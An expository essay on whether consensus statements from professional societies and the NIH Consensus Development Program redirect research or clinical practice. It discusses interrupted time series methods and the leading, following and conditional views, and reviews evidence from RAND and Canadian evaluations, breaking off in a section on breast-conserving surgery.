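# Do Consensus Statements from Professional Societies Redirect Research?

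## What consensus statements are and what counts as redirecting research

A consensus statement is a document setting out what a group of experts, convened by a society or public body, jointly believes or recommends. Medicine has a long tradition of them. Professional societies such as the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, for instance, have published joint guidelines on treating heart attacks. National academies, which advise governments on science, and government agencies also issue consensus statements. Computing societies have taken up the form too. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society of AI researchers, published a panel report on the future of AI research. The people who write such documents generally hope that somebody will act on them. Whether researchers then study different things from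 those they would have studied anyway is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as redirecting research.

In a practice statement, experts tell practitioners what to do. A famous example came from a 1984 conference on cholesterol and heart disease at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency. The panel recommended that Americans aged two and over eat less total fat, saturated fat and cholesterol. Baratz's *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program* collects the objections of critics, who complained that the panel had extrapolated from results in high-risk men taking a cholesterol-lowering drug to dietary advice for nearly everybody.

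In a research agenda, the experts list the questions that a field should study next. After a workshop in London in June 1989, ten people from five countries drafted one about consensus statements themselves. In *Recommendations for Strengthening Consensus Development for Assessing Health Technologies*, Breart, Goodman and colleagues called for studies of whether consensus conferences change medical practice, and under what conditions. The group also asked, if conferences do not change practice, "do they confirm prevailing practices?" They were thinking of doctors, but the same questions apply to research.

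Many consensus documents are both practice statements and research agendas. NIH panels mostly wrote practice statements, but their last question was usually about directions for future research, so even a conference on a surgical technique produced a short research agenda.

### The NIH programme

The most studied consensus statements came from NIH's Consensus Development Program, which ran from 1977 to 2013, rather than from a professional society. Nobody has measured a good deal about societies' statements, so we have to rely on evaluations of the NIH program to fill those gaps, and the program's peculiarities therefore matter.

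Perry's *Consensus Development* (1988) traces the programme to alarm in Congress in 1976 over health care costs. Expensive technologies such as coronary bypass surgery and electronic fetal monitoring had spread through hospitals without adequate study of their safety or effectiveness. Senator Jacob Javits wrote to NIH director Donald Fredrickson that doctors had often accepted innovations "only to have them later prove to be of limited value or dangerous". Senator Edward Kennedy asked whether some institution should keep reviewing old medical knowledge as well as new. Fredrickson commissioned a study, which Perry led.

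The white paper that followed, NIH's *The Responsibilities of the National Institutes of Health* (1977), includes a chart that runs from the development of knowledge, through consensus, to dissemination and application. The chart also has a box for identifying gaps in knowledge, so research was part of the design from the beginning. The planners divided consensus into "technical consensus", on whether a treatment was safe and effective, and "interface consensus", on cost, law and ethics. NIH kept the technical part for itself and held its first conference, on breast cancer screening, in September 1977. The wider questions went to a new National Center for Health Care Technology, which Congress established in 1978. That centre could pay for research in the new areas it identified, and its assessments directly informed what Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, would cover.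 According to Baratz, budget cuts stopped its work in 1981. NIH's technical consensus programme continued, but without the centre's money for research.

NIH required a conference topic to matter to public health, to have enough evidence for a panel to work from, and to involve either a scientific controversy or a gap between what researchers knew and what doctors did. According to NIH's *FAQs*, conferences typically took place when strong evidence already existed but had not yet reached widespread practice.

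Planning then took 12 to 15 months. A committee of NIH staff, outside experts and the future chair drafted four to six questions and nominated the panel. Jacoby's *Consensus Development at NIH* (1993) puts the usual panel at 10 to 15 people, among them laboratory researchers, practising doctors, statisticians and members of the public. Staff searched the literature to make sure no panellist had published a position on the topic, because NIH wanted something like a jury. For a day and a half, experts testified before the panel and an audience of 200 to 1,100 people. The panel then wrote its draft in private, sometimes into the early hours. On the third morning the chair read the draft aloud and took comments, and the panel made final revisions before speaking to the press. Panels could record minority opinions, but *Consensus Development at the NIH*, a review by the Institute of Medicine,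 the health arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, found they had done so only twice.

This seems a reasonable way to get an impartial verdict on a treatment, but an odd way to set research priorities. People chosen because they had published no view on a subject wrote down what its specialists should study next, and they answered that question last of several, at the end of a long night.

NIH also limited the programme's ability to redirect research. Staff attended the drafting partly to ensure that the panel did not address recommendations to a specific person or agency, so a panel could not write "the National Cancer Institute should fund a trial". The office running the conferences had, in NIH's words, "no granting or contracting authority" over the topics. The institutes that co-sponsored a conference funded research in the area, but staff kept them apart from the panel to protect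 its independence.

Some of this caution came from the doctors' reaction. Perry recalls that the head of the American College of Surgeons suggested a boycott and that one medical society threatened to sue. *Between Bench and Bedside* (2018), a history of the programme, describes administrators who tried throughout its life to bring new knowledge to doctors without appearing to regulate them. The programme's mild official purpose was to evaluate evidence and produce a statement useful to health professionals and the public. The Institute of Medicine's *Recommendations for Program Structure* urged NIH to say outright that the goal was to change the behaviour of people giving and paying for care. Nobody had set the programme up chiefly to change what scientists study, so it would be unfair to judge it a failure on that basis alone.

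NIH retired the programme in 2013, after more than 160 statements. The last conference, on diagnosing gestational diabetes, took place in March that year. NIH Office of Disease Prevention's *Consensus Development Program* explains that few organisations reviewed medical evidence in 1977, but many did by 2013. The programme's successor, Pathways to Prevention, is meant to identify gaps in research, so it comes much closer to setting research agendas.

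### From awareness to topic share

After a panel publishes its statement, people may hear of it, practitioners may change what they do, researchers may cite it, funders may put money into its subject, and the subject may eventually take up a larger part of the field's work. These effects run from the easiest to bring about to the hardest. Keeping them in order helps because people often pass off evidence for an early effect as evidence for a later one.

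Doctors can know of a guideline without following it. In a survey of doctors at one Khartoum hospital, *Adherence of doctors to hypertension clinical guidelines in academy charity teaching hospital*, 92% knew of the guidelines on high blood pressure and 71% reported using them, but only 38% adhered to them. Mickan and colleagues reviewed 11 studies covering 29 recommendations in *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines*. They describe leakage as the loss of some doctors at each step from being aware of a recommendation to agreeing with it, adopting it and adhering to it.

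Even people who know a consensus statement thoroughly may disagree with it, and this can limit its influence. In 1997 an NIH panel declined to recommend routine mammograms for all women in their forties. Richard Klausner, the director of the National Cancer Institute, publicly disagreed right after the panel's briefing. Few people knew the statement better or controlled more research money. "It is reasonable to agree to disagree," he said, according to The Cancer Letter, and he promised that his institute would continue its own evaluation.

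Practice can change without leaving a mark on the scientific literature. A surgeon who gives up an operation after reading a statement probably writes no paper about it. A successful practice statement might even reduce research on its subject, since a panel that declares a question settled takes away part of the reason for running another trial. So a change in practice, which is what most evaluations of medical statements looked for, tells us little about research in either direction. (The practice record is itself patchy: Perry, who had every reason to be generous, thought that doctors' behaviour had changed after some conferences and apparently not after others.)

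Citations are the easiest effect to count, but they are easy to overrate. Adding a reference takes almost no effort, and researchers who planned a study before a statement was published will readily cite it in their opening paragraph to show that the subject matters. Heavy citation does show that a statement was visible. To show that it brought in money, one would have to find a funder who changed a decision because of it.

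More funding for a topic does not necessarily change the balance of a field. A funder may announce a programme on the panel's topic and award the grants to laboratories that already worked on it, or to laboratories that describe their old work in the new vocabulary. The rest of the field may also be growing. If grants on the topic double while all grants in the field double, the topic share (the fraction of the field's papers or grants that deal with the topic) stays the same. Topic share is the measure closest to the ordinary sense of "redirect", because it rises only when the share of other topics falls. However, somebody has to decide which papers belong to the topic, and authors can change how a paper is classified by changing a keyword.

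Later steps can happen without the earlier ones. Researchers can take up a question without new money, and a funder can act on a research agenda that no practitioner has read.

### Redirection and the counterfactual

Redirection is a change in what people study or fund that would not have happened without the statement. Nobody observes what would have happened otherwise (the counterfactual), so every claim that a statement had an effect rests on a guess about it, whether or not the person making the claim says so.

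Comparing the number of papers on a topic before a consensus statement and some years later measures the statement's effect only if the number would otherwise have stayed the same. This is the most common assumption, but if work on the topic was already growing, the comparison mixes the statement's effect with the baseline trend, the rate at which the topic was growing or shrinking anyway.

This mistake is especially easy to make with consensus panels because of how their topics are chosen. NIH required a topic to have a solid base of evidence, which takes years of work to build up. By the time a panel met, the shift was often nearly over. Jacoby points out that computed tomography (CT) scanning was already widespread, with an established pattern of use, before NIH held a conference on it in 1981. The breast cancer conferences of 1979 and 1980 took up procedures, including radical mastectomy,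 that clinicians had already discredited. The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that consensus conferences have tended to come after the controversy was over, in a book that Wilde reviews in *Miriam Solomon's Making Medical Knowledge*. Something similar probably happens with research agendas. A society convenes a panel on a subject because its members are already talking about it, and people who talk about a subject are often about to publish on it.

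Soumerai, Starr and Majumdar (2015), in *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?*, describe a hospital safety campaign rather than a consensus statement. The 100,000 Lives Campaign began in American hospitals in January 2005, and its organisers announced that it had saved 122,300 lives in 18 months. The organisers' study had measured death rates for only one year before the start. Soumerai and colleagues looked up the earlier years and found that deaths per 100 hospital discharges had fallen from 2.72 in 1993 to 2.13 in 2004, or about 0.05 a year. In the campaign's first two years, the rate fell by 0.04 and 0.05. The campaign probably did not change the trend, but by then several European countries had copied it.

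The same article describes a randomised trial of whether respected local doctors could persuade colleagues to use better drugs for heart attacks. Prescribing also improved in the control hospitals, where nobody had done any persuading. Over the same period, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association had released new guidelines, the federal government had launched a programme on the same drugs, and journals and newspapers had covered heart attack research extensively. A before-and-after study of the guidelines would have attributed the whole improvement to them. The trial had a control group to guard against that error, but the guidelines went to every hospital at once, which left no control group for measuring their effect. The same is usually true of consensus statements.

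A before-and-after comparison can also mislead when there is no steady trend. *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* warns of regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high or low values to be followed by values closer to the average. If a panel meets because interest in a topic has surged, that interest may subside afterwards, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the statement caused the decline.

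### Interrupted time series

The usual remedy is an interrupted time series, a method that compares a trend before and after an event and looks for a jump or a change of slope. The analyst fits a line to the years before the statement, extends it into the years after, and treats the extended line as the counterfactual. For research topics a convenient version is

log(rate) = a + b·time + c·after + d·(time since the statement)·after

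The rate is the topic share in a given year, for instance papers on the topic per 1,000 papers in the field. "Time" is the number of years since the start of the series. "After" is 0 in the years before the statement and 1 from then on, so the last two terms are zero until the statement appears.

- **a** is the starting level, on the logarithmic scale.
- **b** is the baseline trend. Taking logarithms turns steady percentage growth into a straight line, so a topic growing by 12% a year has b = log(1.12), about 0.113.
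- **c** is the immediate jump (or drop) when the statement comes out.
- **d** is the change in the growth rate afterwards. If d is zero, the topic went on growing at its old pace.

In an invented example, a topic's share of the papers in its field grows by 12% a year for five years, reaching 20 in every 1,000 when a society publishes a research agenda on it. Five years later the share is 40 in every 1,000, and the society's president correctly says that attention to the topic has doubled since the agenda. If the earlier growth rate had simply continued, the share would have reached about 35.

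| Years since the agenda (invented data) | Papers per 1,000, observed | Papers per 1,000, if the old trend had continued |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 23.0 | 22.4 |
| 2 | 26.4 | 25.1 |
| 3 | 30.3 | 28.1 |
| 4 | 34.8 | 31.5 |
| 5 | 40.0 | 35.2 |

Growth at 12% for five years multiplies the share by 1.76, which would take it from 20 to about 35 papers per 1,000 without the agenda. Of the 20 additional papers per 1,000, roughly 15 come from the baseline trend and at most 5 from the agenda. In the model's terms, c is zero and d is about 0.025, because growth rose from 12% to a little under 15% a year. That would still be a real effect, but much smaller than a doubling.

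For c to mean the immediate jump, the last term has to use time since the statement, not time since the start of the series. Wang, Nonzee and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses*, show that the two versions fit identical lines but give the coefficient on "after" different meanings, and that published studies have sometimes confused them. With the invented data and the clock started at year −5, that coefficient would be about −0.13, which a reader could mistake for an immediate fall of 12% even though there was no fall.

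The result also depends heavily on b, the earlier growth rate. If that rate had been 14% a year instead of 12%, the projected figure for year 5 would be 38.5 and the agenda's contribution would be only 1.5 papers per 1,000. At 10%, the contribution would be nearly 8. The method can also miss a real effect, because no topic can grow by 12% a year for ever. If the topic was about to level off and the agenda kept it growing, the projection is too high and the agenda's contribution looks too small.

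Analysts have less freedom to find what they want if they decide beforehand what an effect should look like. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, insist on this step. Their worked example is the Italian ban on smoking in public places, after which hospital admissions for acute heart trouble in Sicily fell by 11%. They looked for an immediate drop because there was evidence that the acute effects of smoke wear off quickly. Research changes more slowly because scientists need time to win grants and publish, so redirection ought to appear as a change of slope, perhaps after a lag of some years. A sharp jump in the first year after a statement more likely reflects commentaries, special issues and new labels on old work.

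Short series make all of this less reliable. In *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021) re-analysed 190 published series with six standard methods. Statistical significance differed between methods in 4% to 25% of the series, depending on which two were compared. Half of those series had 41 or more data points. Yearly counts of papers for a decade on either side of a statement give 20, and counts in neighbouring years tend to be similar, which leads simple methods to understate uncertainty.

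Even a well-estimated change in slope can't separate the effect of a consensus statement from the effects of other events around the same time, such as a new drug, a scandal or an act of Congress. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend adding a comparison series that the event could not have affected, which here would mean a similar topic on which no panel wrote. Such topics are hard to find because panels usually have a reason for passing over a topic, and that reason may make it a poor comparison.

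## Three views of what a statement does

Many organisers of consensus statements think the statements lead researchers and funders to change course. Sceptics think the statements mostly record a change already under way, or that hardly anybody acts on them. An intermediate view is that a statement matters once somebody with money or authority adopts it. These are the leading, following and conditional views. Most of their defenders were arguing about medical practice, so applying their arguments to research takes extra steps.

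### The leading view

Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who set up the consensus programme, gave an early version of the leading view in 1978. In *Consensus Development in Biomedicine*, a critical study of the programme, Markle and Chubin (1987) quote his hope that conferences would "hasten resolution of scientific issues" and lay out what researchers did and did not know. "Hasten" implies that the answer would have come later without the conference.

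For research, the argument is that most scientists know only their own part of a field, so a panel that has reviewed the whole subject can notice an important question that nobody is working on. The panel's members are well known and come from different institutions, so their agreement carries more weight than the enthusiasm of one researcher seeking a grant.

The statement then becomes useful to people applying for funding. They have to persuade reviewers that their question matters, which is hardest when the question is neglected, because there is little earlier work to cite. A sentence from a respected society helps. It also helps the funder's staff, who answer to a board or a legislature and may have to defend their support for an unfashionable subject. *Ideometrics*, a December 2025 paper on ways of ranking research ideas, describes expert panels as turning subjective expertise into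 "defensible, consensus-based research recommendations".

A consensus statement can redirect research without anyone having to obey the panel. It is enough if a few applicants choose the question it names over another they liked about as well, and a few reviewers score their applications slightly higher. The first grants pay for students who stay with the topic, and the students' papers make the next application easier to write.

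The argument assumes that researchers stayed away from a topic because they lacked a justification for studying it. But they may have stayed away because nobody had a good method, the data were expensive, or the work was dull and did little for a career, and a statement changes none of those conditions.

It also assumes that the panel wrote something definite, which is difficult for a group. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert defines joint acceptance as an open agreement among members to let a claim stand as the group's position, whatever each of them privately believes. The philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore object that a group can meet this standard with a claim so weak that anyone could sign it. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel give an example in *Explicating different ways of consensus making at the interface*. The biochemist Peter Mitchell published a table showing growing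 support for his chemiosmotic hypothesis, about how ions move across concentration differences. The version everyone supported had so little content that some declared opponents of the hypothesis endorsed it too. A research agenda as vague as "more work on long-term outcomes" would not redirect research, because every applicant could cite it.

If the leading view is right, work on the questions a panel named should start growing faster within a few years of the statement's publication, while work on similar questions it left out should not. This should happen even when no agency has launched a programme on the subject.

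### The following view: statements come too late

The philosopher Miriam Solomon argued in 2007 that NIH's conferences came either too late or too early to settle anything. By the time NIH had the solid evidence it required for a consensus conference, she said, the researchers who had produced and read that evidence had usually drawn their conclusions. When the evidence was weaker, NIH held a State-of-the-Science Conference instead, but the panel could not produce the missing data by talking. The long planning gave experts still more time to agree before the panel met. John Ferguson, who directed the programme for many years, wrote in 1993 that organisers often knew the likely outcome and used the conference to inform doctors of it.

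McClimans, in a review of Solomon's 2015 book *Making Medical Knowledge*, says the problem got worse in the programme's later years. From the 2000s, NIH commissioned a report on the evidence before each conference. A panel that went further than the report would have been going beyond the evidence, so the report more or less fixed the consensus before the panel met. Fins (2016), in another review of the book, asks what was left for the experts to decide once they had the facts.

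Solomon regards the conferences as rituals that gave established results a stamp of approval, but she does not conclude that they were useless. She calls them a "rhetorically efficacious way to get the word out". She says their audience includes professional groups, drug companies and insurers, which adapt the statements for their own purposes. NIH came to describe the conferences in much the same way. The goal stated in NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program* is to "consolidate, solidify, and broadly disseminate" well-supported recommendations, which is much more modest than what Fredrickson hoped for in 1978.

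Solomon's two main examples are a 1994 conference on *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium behind most stomach ulcers, and a 2002 conference on hepatitis C. Before the 1994 meeting, large trials had already persuaded researchers and many leading clinicians that antibiotics worked. The 2002 meeting came a year after the US drug regulator approved new ways of prescribing the main treatments.

Kosolosky and Van Bouwel object that Solomon never explains why these two conferences are typical of the more than 157 that NIH had held. They also ask what she means by a prior consensus, since several studies with similar findings are not yet an agreement among experts. If conferences only announce what experts already believe, it is odd that NIH's 1977 conference on breast cancer screening and a Danish one in 1983 reached different conclusions. The Danish panel did not recommend general mammographic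 screening, even for women over 50. Solomon attributes the difference to countries' different resources and values, and says that conferences help to make policy as well as to report science.

The complaint about the two examples is fair, but the dilemma follows from NIH's own rule about evidence, which applied to every consensus conference. When the Institute of Medicine reviewed the programme, it suggested that staff should look at what doctors were doing, as well as the state of the science, before picking a topic. This was a partial remedy, because it would have helped NIH find subjects on which practice still lagged but would not have helped a panel get ahead of the researchers.

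Solomon's argument has a more serious gap when applied to research agendas. It is about a panel's verdicts, such as whether antibiotics cure ulcers, rather than its list of open questions. The 1994 panel, for instance, asked for research on which infected patients were likely to develop stomach cancer, a question that had no settled answer for the panel to repeat. Solomon herself thought that the new material in the 2002 hepatitis C statement was its advice on prevention and its directions for research. The timing argument extends to agendas only if scientists were already planning the studies on the list. This is quite plausible, because the 20 to 30 experts who testified at a conference were often the people who would run the next studies, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

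One version of the view that consensus statements follow research implies that a topic's share of research should already be rising steeply when the panel meets. Afterwards, the share should keep rising at the same rate or level off as researchers finish with the subject.

### The following view: statements are too weak

Jonathan Lomas, a Canadian health policy researcher who had earlier studied how obstetricians responded to a national guideline, was also sceptical. In *Words without action* (Lomas, 1991), he reviews how recommendations are produced and circulated, and writes that existing evaluations had found "little or no evidence of consensus recommendations leading to action". He admits that a reader might then wonder why he spent so much of the review on better ways of producing them.

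On this view, a recommendation might be well timed, clear and correct and still change very little, because publishing it only gives people information. A doctor who reads it goes back to the same habits, colleagues, patients and payment rules as before.

Lomas was writing about health care, but a similar argument applies to scientists, perhaps more strongly. A laboratory head has equipment for one kind of experiment, staff trained to do it, and a grant with two years left to run. Reading that a society considers another question more important changes none of this. But scientists are always looking for their next project, while doctors are not usually looking for a new way to deliver babies. It isn't obvious which matters more, the existing commitments or the search for new projects.

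Solomon and Lomas can both be right about the same statement. Specialists may have agreed years earlier while ordinary practitioners carry on as before, so the statement comes too late to influence the specialists and is too weak to change what the practitioners do. The two arguments still lead to different expectations about the data. If Solomon is right, the topic should have been growing quickly before publication, whereas if Lomas is right, it need not have been growing, and a topic that wasn't growing before the statement should not start growing after it.

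### The conditional view

Lomas still thought recommendations were worth producing, partly because other people can use them in audits, budgets and research protocols. The conditional view is based on this idea. A hospital can check its records against a recommendation and ask doctors to explain the exceptions. An insurer can pay for the treatment the panel endorsed and refuse to pay for the one it rejected. The designers of a large trial can write a recommended outcome measure into the protocol, which every clinic in the trial then has to follow. In each case, somebody other than the panel applies the pressure, using a text from the panel that is specific enough for the purpose.

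The liver transplant conference of June 1983, which Markle and Chubin describe in detail, shows how a panel's choice of words can affect Medicare coverage. Medicare did not pay for experimental procedures, and in April 1980 staff at the responsible NIH institute, answering a Medicare-related request, had called liver transplantation "still largely an experimental procedure". If doctors came to regard it as standard treatment, Medicare would have to reconsider. An official in NIH's conference office told Markle and Chubin that the agency that ran Medicare, which was "facing the decision on whether to reimburse", had basically chosen the topic.

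A congressman urged the government to reconsider labelling liver transplants experimental. In February 1982 the surgeon general, C. Everett Koop, recommended that the government find money for the transplant unit at the University of Pittsburgh. He also recommended declaring the operation no longer experimental for children up to the age of six, so that Medicaid, the insurance programme for poorer Americans, would cover it. Parents were pleading on television for donor livers. Officials at the NIH institute opposed a conference because they thought there were too few clinical data and feared a media circus.

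This case does not fit Solomon's pattern very well. NIH's own specialists thought the conference was too early, and it went ahead because a payer needed an answer. But the case does show a problem with the conditional view. The body that would act on the statement had helped bring it about, and Markle and Chubin argue that events before the conference shaped the panel's conclusions. An agency that has mostly decided what to do may want a panel mainly to shield itself from criticism.

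The conditional view can also become trivial. If a funder spends 50 million dollars on a topic, research on it will grow, and the money alone is enough to explain the growth. The statement made a difference only if it led the funder to act sooner, spend more, or choose different questions. Good evidence would be a funding call that adopted specific items from the panel's list, especially items in which the funder had shown no earlier interest.

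If the conditional view is right, visible change should follow the few statements that somebody adopted, and little should change after the rest. The change should begin at adoption. If a funder takes up an agenda four years after publication, research during those four years should look like research before publication.

### Narrowing a field and serving a society

All of this assumes that redirecting research would be good. One reason to doubt this is that a science may not need agreement. Solomon (2001), in *Consensus in Science*, points to many cases in which scientists made progress without agreeing, and concludes that consensus has no special claim to rationality or truth. Scientists who disagree tend to try different things. If a statement persuades most of them to work on the same six questions, the field loses some of that variety and doesn't learn what the abandoned projects would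 have found.

Fins lists among the weaknesses of consensus panels that they may settle open questions too early. Markle and Chubin go further and describe the NIH programme as a way of containing controversy by giving official approval to uncertain science. They cite an evaluation of the conferences from 1980 to 1982. Harvard, Johns Hopkins and the Mayo Medical School each had people at more than half of them, and only five of the 84 questions put to the panels concerned ethics, law or economics. Even if all its members are honest, a panel with a narrow membership and brief will probably write a narrow agenda.

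Beatty and Moore reply that a position should count as the group's only if the members, including those who lost the argument, agree that the deliberation was good. The group can then publish the minority view without embarrassment, and readers can see that the majority position was seriously contested. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel think this condition is too demanding for minorities, who often do not want to concede anything. Even so, a research agenda that reported which questions divided the panel would probably narrow a field less than one that hid the disagreement.

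John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher known for his work on unreliable medical findings, argued in a 2018 article that professional societies should stop writing clinical guidelines and definitions of diseases. *Making the case for primary care-led, federally funded clinical practice guidelines* (2019) lists among his premises the financial conflicts of interest that persist on guideline panels and the shortage of experts in research methods. Specialists also tend to overrate their own subject. In a Spanish journal editorial on the article, the vascular surgeon Fernández-Samos observes that something an expert considers crucial may matter less to a less involved reviewer. Mad in America's *Treatment Guidelines Should Not Be Written by Professional Societies and Insiders* quotes Ioannidis's suggestion that societies could keep paying for guidelines "without their own experts authoring them".

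Ioannidis was concerned with treatments, but research agendas involve a similar conflict of interest. When a society announces that its field needs more research on some question, its own members are the most likely to receive the grants. They may sincerely believe the research is needed, since people usually go into a field because they think its questions are important.

An obvious objection to Ioannidis's remedy is that outsiders know less. NIH's jury-like panels came close to that remedy, and Solomon counted the missing expertise among the programme's faults. *Professional Society Guidelines*, a response to Ioannidis from the advocacy group American Council on Science and Health, proposes a compromise in which retired specialists write the guidelines, because they keep their knowledge but no longer have financial conflicts. That might work for guidelines, but it seems less promising for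 a research agenda, since retired specialists may favour the questions of their own generation. The same response quotes the cardiologist Milton Packer, who says that guidelines are only their authors' opinions and that nobody should worship them. If readers took that advice, societies could do little damage but would also have little ability to lead research.

The fear of narrowing depends on statements having some influence. If researchers ignore statements, there is no reason to worry that researchers will all crowd onto the same six questions. Evidence for the leading view would therefore make this objection more pressing, while evidence for Lomas's position would make it largely irrelevant.

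### What would tell the views apart

| | Leading view | Following view | Conditional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does behaviour change without enforcement? | Yes, because people find the statement persuasive or useful | No more than it was changing already | Rarely |
| Do neglected questions gain? | Yes, and they should gain the most | No | Only those that a funder or other authority takes up |
| When does money move? | Soon after publication, partly through ordinary grant competitions, before any funder commits to a programme | Before the statement, or not at all | After a funder commits |

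Enforcement works differently in research than in a hospital, because no society can order a scientist to change topic. The nearest equivalents are a funded call for proposals, a journal's rule that makes some practice a condition of publication, and a regulator's demand for a certain kind of study.

Neglected questions are the best test of the leading view, because if research on a topic had been flat for ten years, an earlier trend can't explain any later growth. The analyst should use the earlier record to establish which questions were neglected, because people who write research agendas tend to describe every question on them as neglected.

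Grants may follow a statement, as someone who holds the leading view would expect, even though the decision to fund them came before it. A funder announces a programme months or years after its staff decide to have one, and those staff may have helped to plan the statement. Checking for this requires the date of the decision, which funders seldom publish.

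## Whether clinicians and researchers changed what they did

Most of the evidence on whether people act on consensus statements comes from medicine, because hospitals and insurers routinely record what doctors do, which lets researchers compare care before and after a statement. Several teams have done this for NIH's conferences, and a Canadian team also asked doctors to describe their own practice.

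### The RAND evaluation

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, evaluated NIH's consensus programme in the 1980s. *Changing Medical Practice Through Technology Assessment* (Kanouse, Brook and colleagues, 1989) examined how well NIH publicised its conferences, what doctors knew and thought about them, and whether care changed.

For the last question, the RAND team read the records of 2,770 patients at ten hospitals in Washington state. They checked the patients' care against 12 recommendations from four conferences, on breast cancer surgery, a laboratory test for breast tumours, caesarean birth and coronary bypass surgery. They sampled care from each of the two years before a conference and from a year starting nine months after it. Comparing the first two years let them see whether practice was already changing. Harold Sox's *Effectiveness Research and Changing Physician Practice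 Patterns* gives the figures for four of the recommendations.

| Recommendation | Two years before (% of cases) | One year before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total mastectomy with removal of lymph nodes in early breast cancer | 74 | 79 | 84 |
| Oestrogen receptor test on each breast tumour | 54 | 78 | 86 |
| Trial of labour for low-risk women with an earlier caesarean | 6 | 11 | 29 |
| Coronary angiogram on first admission for unstable angina | 14 | 29 | 24 |

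Sox thinks the conference increased use of the oestrogen receptor test, because use afterwards was significantly higher than in the two earlier periods combined. But that comparison ignores the trend. Use rose by 24 percentage points between the first two periods and by only 8 over the longer interval that followed. Growth had to slow as use approached 100%, so the slowdown does not prove that the conference failed. The figures are about as consistent with the conference having no effect as with it persuading some of the last clinicians who were not using the test.

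The caesarean result is also hard to interpret. The RAND team found no measurable effect of the conference, even though trials of labour rose from 11% to 29%. Whether one agrees depends on how one extends the earlier trend, and the first two readings are too few to show which method is right. A straight line through them gives about 20% for the third period, well below the actual rate, whereas steady percentage growth gives about 32%.

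Across all the recommendations, compliance rose more slowly after the conferences than before them. Doctors had plenty of room to improve, since on 6 of the 11 criteria that Sox counts, fewer than half of patients received the recommended care in the year after the conference. *Changing Practice Patterns in the Management of Primary Breast Cancer* (1990), a study of 573 patients, had a similar result. Surgeons did not increase their use of the two-step procedure, in which they take a biopsy and discuss the options with the patient before operating.

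Many doctors may not have heard of the conferences, but better publicity might not have changed their practice much. Kaluzny's *Dissemination and Impact of Consensus Development Statements* reports that 41% of a national sample of American doctors were aware of the programme, with cancer specialists the most familiar and family doctors the least. In Sweden, 86% to 94% of the doctors in each target group knew about a given conference, but only 7% to 10% said it had led to some change in their practice.

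Comparing doctors who knew about a conference with those who didn't can also mislead an evaluator. In the RAND study, doctors who knew about a breast cancer conference differed from other doctors in how well they complied, but they had differed before the conference too. The aware doctors read more journals, spent 30% more time on continuing education and were more likely to teach. An evaluator who surveyed doctors only once, after the conference, would have wrongly attributed the difference in compliance to it.

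The RAND team may have stopped looking for changes in practice too soon. In 1984 an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* had already called the caesarean conference of September 1980 a short-term failure, and Mortimer Rosen replied that the verdict was premature. At least half of the roughly 300 people in the audience were journalists or others who did not practise obstetrics. The first reports reached obstetrics journals in April 1981, and the official document did not appear until October. RAND's "after" year for this conference would have begun around June 1981, so the document came out several months into it.

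The influence of clinical trials on practice is also hard to detect. Sox describes a review by the physician Harvey Fineberg of 28 attempts to trace it. Only ten had usable data, and only two of those gave strong evidence that the published results had changed what doctors did. If the effects of randomised trials are so hard to detect, evaluators should not expect to find much effect from a panel that summarises them.

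### What obstetricians said and what hospitals recorded

Canada's national consensus statement on caesarean birth, released in June 1986, recommended fewer caesareans. *Obstetrical attitudes and practices before and after the Canadian consensus conference statement*, by Pierre, Vayda and colleagues, describes how a team in Ontario that included Lomas tracked the response. The team surveyed obstetricians and hospitals before and after the release and compared their answers with hospital records.

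Between 87% and 94% of the obstetricians said they knew about the statement, and more than 82% agreed with it. A third said they had changed their practice because of it. The obstetricians reported performing caesareans on 61% of women who had already had one, down from 72% before.

Hospital records showed that caesarean rates were between 15% and 49% higher than the obstetricians reported, and that the old upward trend had changed only slightly. The survey alone would have suggested a fall of 11 percentage points. The obstetricians may have been honestly mistaken. They may have remembered the cases in which they followed the advice, and they answered only 67% of questions about its content correctly.

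Obstetricians' attitudes already matched the recommendations before the statement was released, and the case suggests that holding these views did little to change how they delivered babies.

The Canadian researchers then ran a randomised trial of two ways to follow up the guideline. In some hospitals, they audited doctors' records and sent them the results. In others, a local doctor whom colleagues considered influential taught the recommendations. The researchers checked the charts of all 3,552 women in the study, each of whom had had a previous caesarean. After two years, audit and feedback had made no difference, but practice had changed where the local opinion leaders taught the recommendations. The rate of attempted labour there was 46% higher than in the control group and the rate of vaginal birth 85% higher, with no sign of harm to the patients.

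After a Norwegian consensus conference on ultrasound in pregnancy, the average number of scans per woman fell, according to national records. Norway's Health Directorate had adopted the conference's statement as the national guideline, and Kaluzny suspects that this endorsement mattered more than the conference itself. He found studies comparing a conference's advice with recorded practice in three countries, and practice seemed to respond only in Norway.

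### Breast-conserving surgery after 1990

*Treatment of Early-Stage Breast Cancer* (June 1990) is a better candidate for a successful NIH statement. The panel recommended breast-conserving surgery, which removes the tumour and leaves most of the breast, for most women with early invasive cancer. Five years earlier, a large American trial had shown that women who had this surgery survived as long as women who had a mastectomy.

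Surgeons had been slow to respond to the trial, which left a gap between evidence and practice for a panel to close. Among older Medicare inpatients, use of breast-conserving surgery rose only from 14.1% in 1986 to 15.0% in 1990, according to *Minimal Increase in Use of Breast-Conserving Surgery from 1986 to 1990* (1996). The typical hospital treated at most six or seven breast cancer patients a year this way, and a tenth of hospitals did more than half of the conserving operations.

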